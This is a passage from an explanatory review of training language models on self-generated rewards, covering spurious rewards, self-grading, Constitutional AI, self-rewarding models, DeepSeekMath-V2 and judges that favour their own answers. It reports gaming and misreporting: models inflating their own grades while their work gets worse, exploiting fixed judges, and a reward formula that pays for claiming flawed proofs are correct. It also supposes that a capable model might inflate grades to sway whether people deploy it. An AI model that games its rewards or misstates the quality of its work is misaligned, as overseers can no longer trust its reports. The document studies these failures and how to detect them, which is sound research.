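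Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, show why it needs one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the larger of those two models, with several rewards, including one assigned at random. The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper gives these gains on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
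| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Training with majority voting gained 27.1 points, but only 5.7 more than training with the random reward. Rewarding correct answers gained 7.7 points more than the random reward, so the benefit of knowing those answers is also smaller than it first appears.

It is surprising that random rewards have any effect, because with a plain method such as REINFORCE they raise each response's probability as often as they lower it, so the expected change is zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from clipping, a feature of their training method that limits how far one round of updates can change a probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction, a token at 5% can rise only to 6%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. On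 average, this may favour whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%. On models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, spurious rewards often produced no gain.

Later work repeated the effect but disputed the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for a Llama model or harmed it. It attributed much of the gain to the prompt. The Qwen model did badly when questions came in the official chat format, and training largely restored it to its level without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also compared the starting scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. A study that scores the untrained model too low will overstate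 the gain from training.

The model may also have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal gain on another test, LiveMathBench. It also found that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

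*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both accounts. According to *Checking the Checkers*, it finds the clipping bias too small to provide a signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. It likens clipped training on random rewards to training that lowers entropy, since both mainly change how certain the model is. If that is right, a random reward can act much like an intrinsic one.

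Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to avoid testing on memorised ones. They used OLMo 2, whose developers released snapshots from throughout its training. Late in the first phase of training, rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by only 4.3. The next phase used more task-focused data. Shortly after it began, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points from a starting level of 13.5%, a gain that memorised test items can't easily explain.

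They also gave two of these snapshots the same responses and the same random rewards. When the later snapshot had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must therefore come from what each snapshot was ready to learn.

The instruction in the prompt also matters. In another test, random tokens replaced the questions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

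These gains are erratic. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average produced most of it, and across twelve snapshots from the later phase, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The 68.5% figure comes from the best of 32 runs, which can only be identified by checking the correct answers, so it doesn't show what training without answers would reliably achieve. A fair test of a confidence reward would compare its average over all runs with the average for coin-toss rewards, using the same snapshot and prompts.

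## Letting a model grade its own answers

Designers can ask a model to grade its own answer and train on that grade, rather than computing a reward from the model's probabilities. In the simplest case, a model writes a summary, grades it, and receives that grade as its reward. This reward doesn't favor any summary over another, because the model can give any of them the top grade. Several systems have still trained successfully on a model's grades of its own work. In these systems, either the model gets no reward for raising its grades, or something outside the model checks them.

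### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting tested the simplest case against two alternatives:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from letting the grade count.

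The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The model wrote its answer and then its grade, and training adjusted the probabilities of both.

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, this inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and still about 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade earned no reward.

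"Accuracy" here means a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap. A good summary in different words can score low, so some of the 0.55 inflation may come from ROUGE's strictness rather than the model's overconfidence. If accuracy under Honest was also about 0.20, the model gave itself about 0.75 on average. Letting that grade count would then have raised it by only about 0.2, and the rest of the extra inflation would have come from worse summaries.

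Africa and Ting's lemma about tampering predicts the high grades, because tampering always beats honest work that earns less than the maximum. Each round in this experiment has its own reward, so here the lemma just means that a grade of 1 beats any lower grade.

The lemma doesn't show that 500 rounds of training are enough for a model to find this out. It also doesn't show whether the answers get worse, since a model could write excellent summaries and grade them all 1. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, but Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Where answers got worse, one likely cause is that training adjusts the answer along with the grade. If a poor summary happens to get a high grade, training makes both more likely, and no outside score corrects the mistake.

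Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that when quality is ambiguous, the expected reward for honest work is lower, so a model starts inflating its grades sooner. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. If a model gives itself nearly 1 on every task, inflation is close to its error rate, so it is highest where the outside scores are lowest. The Honest condition is better evidence that inflation is linked to ambiguity, because inflation there was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews.

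The experiment covers two small models and a very simple form of tampering. Africa and Ting warn that removing the grade from the reward may not stop a more capable model from inflating its grades, because it might do so to influence whether people deploy it.

### Using verdicts only to rank answers

Selfgrade rewards a model for writing a high grade. A designer can avoid this by using the model's judgments only to choose which of its answers to reinforce.

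Anthropic's researchers did this in 2022 to train an assistant to avoid harm without human labels of harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticises its answer according to a written principle and then rewrites it. It repeats this with other principles, drawn at random.
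3. The researchers train a model on the final rewrites.
4. This model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle.
5. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, mixed with human choices about helpfulness, and use it to train the assistant.

People supplied the ten or so principles, the ratings that trained the first model, and the choices about helpfulness. Crowdworkers also judged the result and preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm.

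Ten sentences could replace thousands of labels because the model had already learned a good deal about harm from human writing. A principle that forbids harmful answers relies on the model's existing concept of harm instead of defining it. Bai and colleagues tested for that concept with 221 comparisons from earlier work. Models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder comparisons. The method still depends on how the model understands the principles, so two models with different notions of harm would get different rewards from the same principle. Bai and colleagues concede that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and think a wider group should redevelop them.

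Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change during training. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept only the judgments that matched the human ranking. The model followed a written scale, giving each answer up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity.

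In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, unless the grades were tied, and trained the model to favour the higher-graded answer in each pair. The resulting model became the judge for the next round.

GPT-4 compared the self-rewarding model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of comparisons after the initial training, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up, also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

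Other models also supplied information. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive versions to decide when to stop training, and a fixed version of Llama 2 wrote the new prompts.

Raising every grade by half a point would not change which answer in a pair gets the higher grade, so the model gains nothing from uniform inflation. Such inflation can do harm only when grades reach the top of the scale and become tied. But if the model consistently misjudges which answers are good, the next model still learns that mistake.

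*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) replaced absolute grades with comparisons. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories that the trained model writes for the same prompt, using one written criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight stories there are 28 comparisons, and each story takes part in seven, so the rewards add up to 28/7 = 4 and average 0.5, however good or bad the stories are.

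A model can learn to exploit weaknesses even in a frozen judge. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on absolute scores from a fixed list of criteria, its reward rose almost to the maximum, but an outside judge found no consistent improvement. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight. On a fiction test judged by GPT-5.2, the model trained this way beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the model trained with a fixed list. Human judges preferred stories from the model trained with added criteria to the original model's 70.5% of the time. No person rated stories during training, but the written criteria did not come from the trained model's own verdicts.

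### Rewarding a verdict for being right

Another approach is to train the model to grade its answers, but reward it for grading accurately. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one model solves a maths problem and then judges whether its final answer is right. It earns part of its reward when this judgement matches the answer key, so it misses that part of the reward if it approves a wrong answer.

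The outside check can be hidden from the critic. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic to judge web pages from only their code and the task's requirements. Browser tests determine which requirements the page meets, and the critic earns reward for identifying them correctly. Later in training, its reward also depends on whether its advice improves the page.

Written proofs are harder to check because they have no final answer to compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model to do better in three stages:

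1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier learned to predict these scores, earning 1 minus the size of its error.
2. The verifier could earn full reward for a correct score while inventing the flaws behind it. Mathematicians therefore also scored its written analyses, and a second checker learned to predict those scores. Adding this checker to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the checker itself.
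3. A proof writer, which started as a copy of the verifier, learned to write a proof followed by an analysis and a grade. The verifier's score for the proof had a weight of 0.76, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment had a weight of 0.24.

The next table compares this reward with Selfgrade, assuming full marks for the written analysis whenever the grade is right:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward under Selfgrade | Reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 |
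|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

For a failed proof, the model now earns more by admitting the failure. But the formula doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt. Suppose it thinks a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Leaving aside the quality of the analysis, giving itself a grade of 1 earns an average of 0.6 for accuracy, a grade of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a grade of 0 earns 0.4, so the model does best by claiming the proof is correct.

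In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested whether the flaws it reported were real. A proof received full marks if these checks confirmed no flaws. A proof with an undetected flaw could therefore receive full marks, although the researchers report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

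Experts also assessed the final proofs. With many attempts and rounds of checking per problem, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge its own proofs usefully, but it originally learned to judge from people who could recognise a valid proof.

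Moonshot AI tried to use tasks with checkable answers to improve how its model Kimi K2 judged answers to tasks without a right answer. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned to judge from collections of preferences. During reinforcement learning, it compared pairs of its own answers using written criteria, some general and some written by people for particular instructions. Throughout this stage, the company kept updating the model's judging with its attempts at tasks that a program could check.

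One criterion forbids the model from explaining why its answer is good, which removes an easy way to influence the judge. Another forbids opening with praise for the user. The company admits that its criteria may favour confident answers even when doubt is appropriate, partly because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong".

Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 user votes. That ranking reflects all of its training, so we can't tell from it how much the self-judging contributed. Practice at spotting wrong sums may not make a model better at judging poems. The checkable tasks can correct general carelessness in the judge, but its standard for a poem still has to come from the preference data and the written criteria.

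### Models that favour their own answers

A model may rank its own answers above other models' answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates can't distinguish this from bias. To separate the two, *Play Favorites* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with an independent judge's scores for the same answers, and adjusts for some judges being more generous than others. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a panel of other models as the reference, so its results are only as reliable as the panel's judgments.

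Recent measurements still show this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the bias. It persisted when the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. The judges therefore seem to favour something in the text, whether or not they are told who wrote it.

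Models may favour their own answers because they find their own phrasing familiar and easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing answers that a judge found about equally predictable. It measures self-preference with a ratio, where values above 1 mean that judges favour their own answers. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was 1.48 on a programming test, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the self-preference there. On a health test it was only 1.03, which leaves little self-preference to explain. On the programming test, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

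Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias if it is closely related to the model being graded. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave like them.

When a model ranks only its own answers, a bonus given equally to all of them has no effect on the ranking, but a preference for familiar phrasing does, because some answers are more typical of the model than others. Training on such rankings would make typical answers more common, much as confidence rewards do. If the judge is a frozen copy of the original model, it may also pull the writer back towards that model's style.

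### Signs of an empty self-grade

Before training starts, a designer can test whether a model's judgments of its own answers are useful. Motwani and colleagues had a model choose the best of several stories it had written, and GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with a single random attempt. The chosen stories won more than half the time, and they won more often when the model had more stories to choose from. If a model's choices do no better than chance in such a test, its judgments are not useful for training, at least by the outside judge's standard.

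The clearest warning sign during training is a reward that keeps rising while an outside score stays flat, as in Llama's summaries and the stories trained on fixed criteria. The outside judge should not belong to the same family as the model in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of judges from several model families. It also proposes a signal for when to stop that takes less compute. This signal is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities, and it tracked the panel's scores. When the reward is the share of comparisons won, its average stays at 0.5 whether or not the answers improve, so the designer has to rely on the outside score.

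Another warning sign is that a model's grades become more alike. If it gives the same grade to all eight of its answers to a prompt, the grades can't be used to train it toward the better ones. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) discards groups of eight with identical rewards for this reason, and Yuan and colleagues discarded tied pairs. They also removed some judging examples with a score of 4 because that score was so common. Discarding ties is sensible, but it can hide the problem unless the designer counts them. A rising count is harmless if outside scores show that the answers have become equally good, but if those scores still differ, the model's grades have stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

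Measuring inflation separately for each kind of task also helps, since an average over arithmetic and summaries could hide a large gap on the summaries. The designer should look at the grades and the outside scores as well as the difference between them, because a harsh outside score can look like inflation. Training a second copy of the model on the same prompts, but with grades that don't affect its reward, shows how much of the inflation comes from rewarding the grades.
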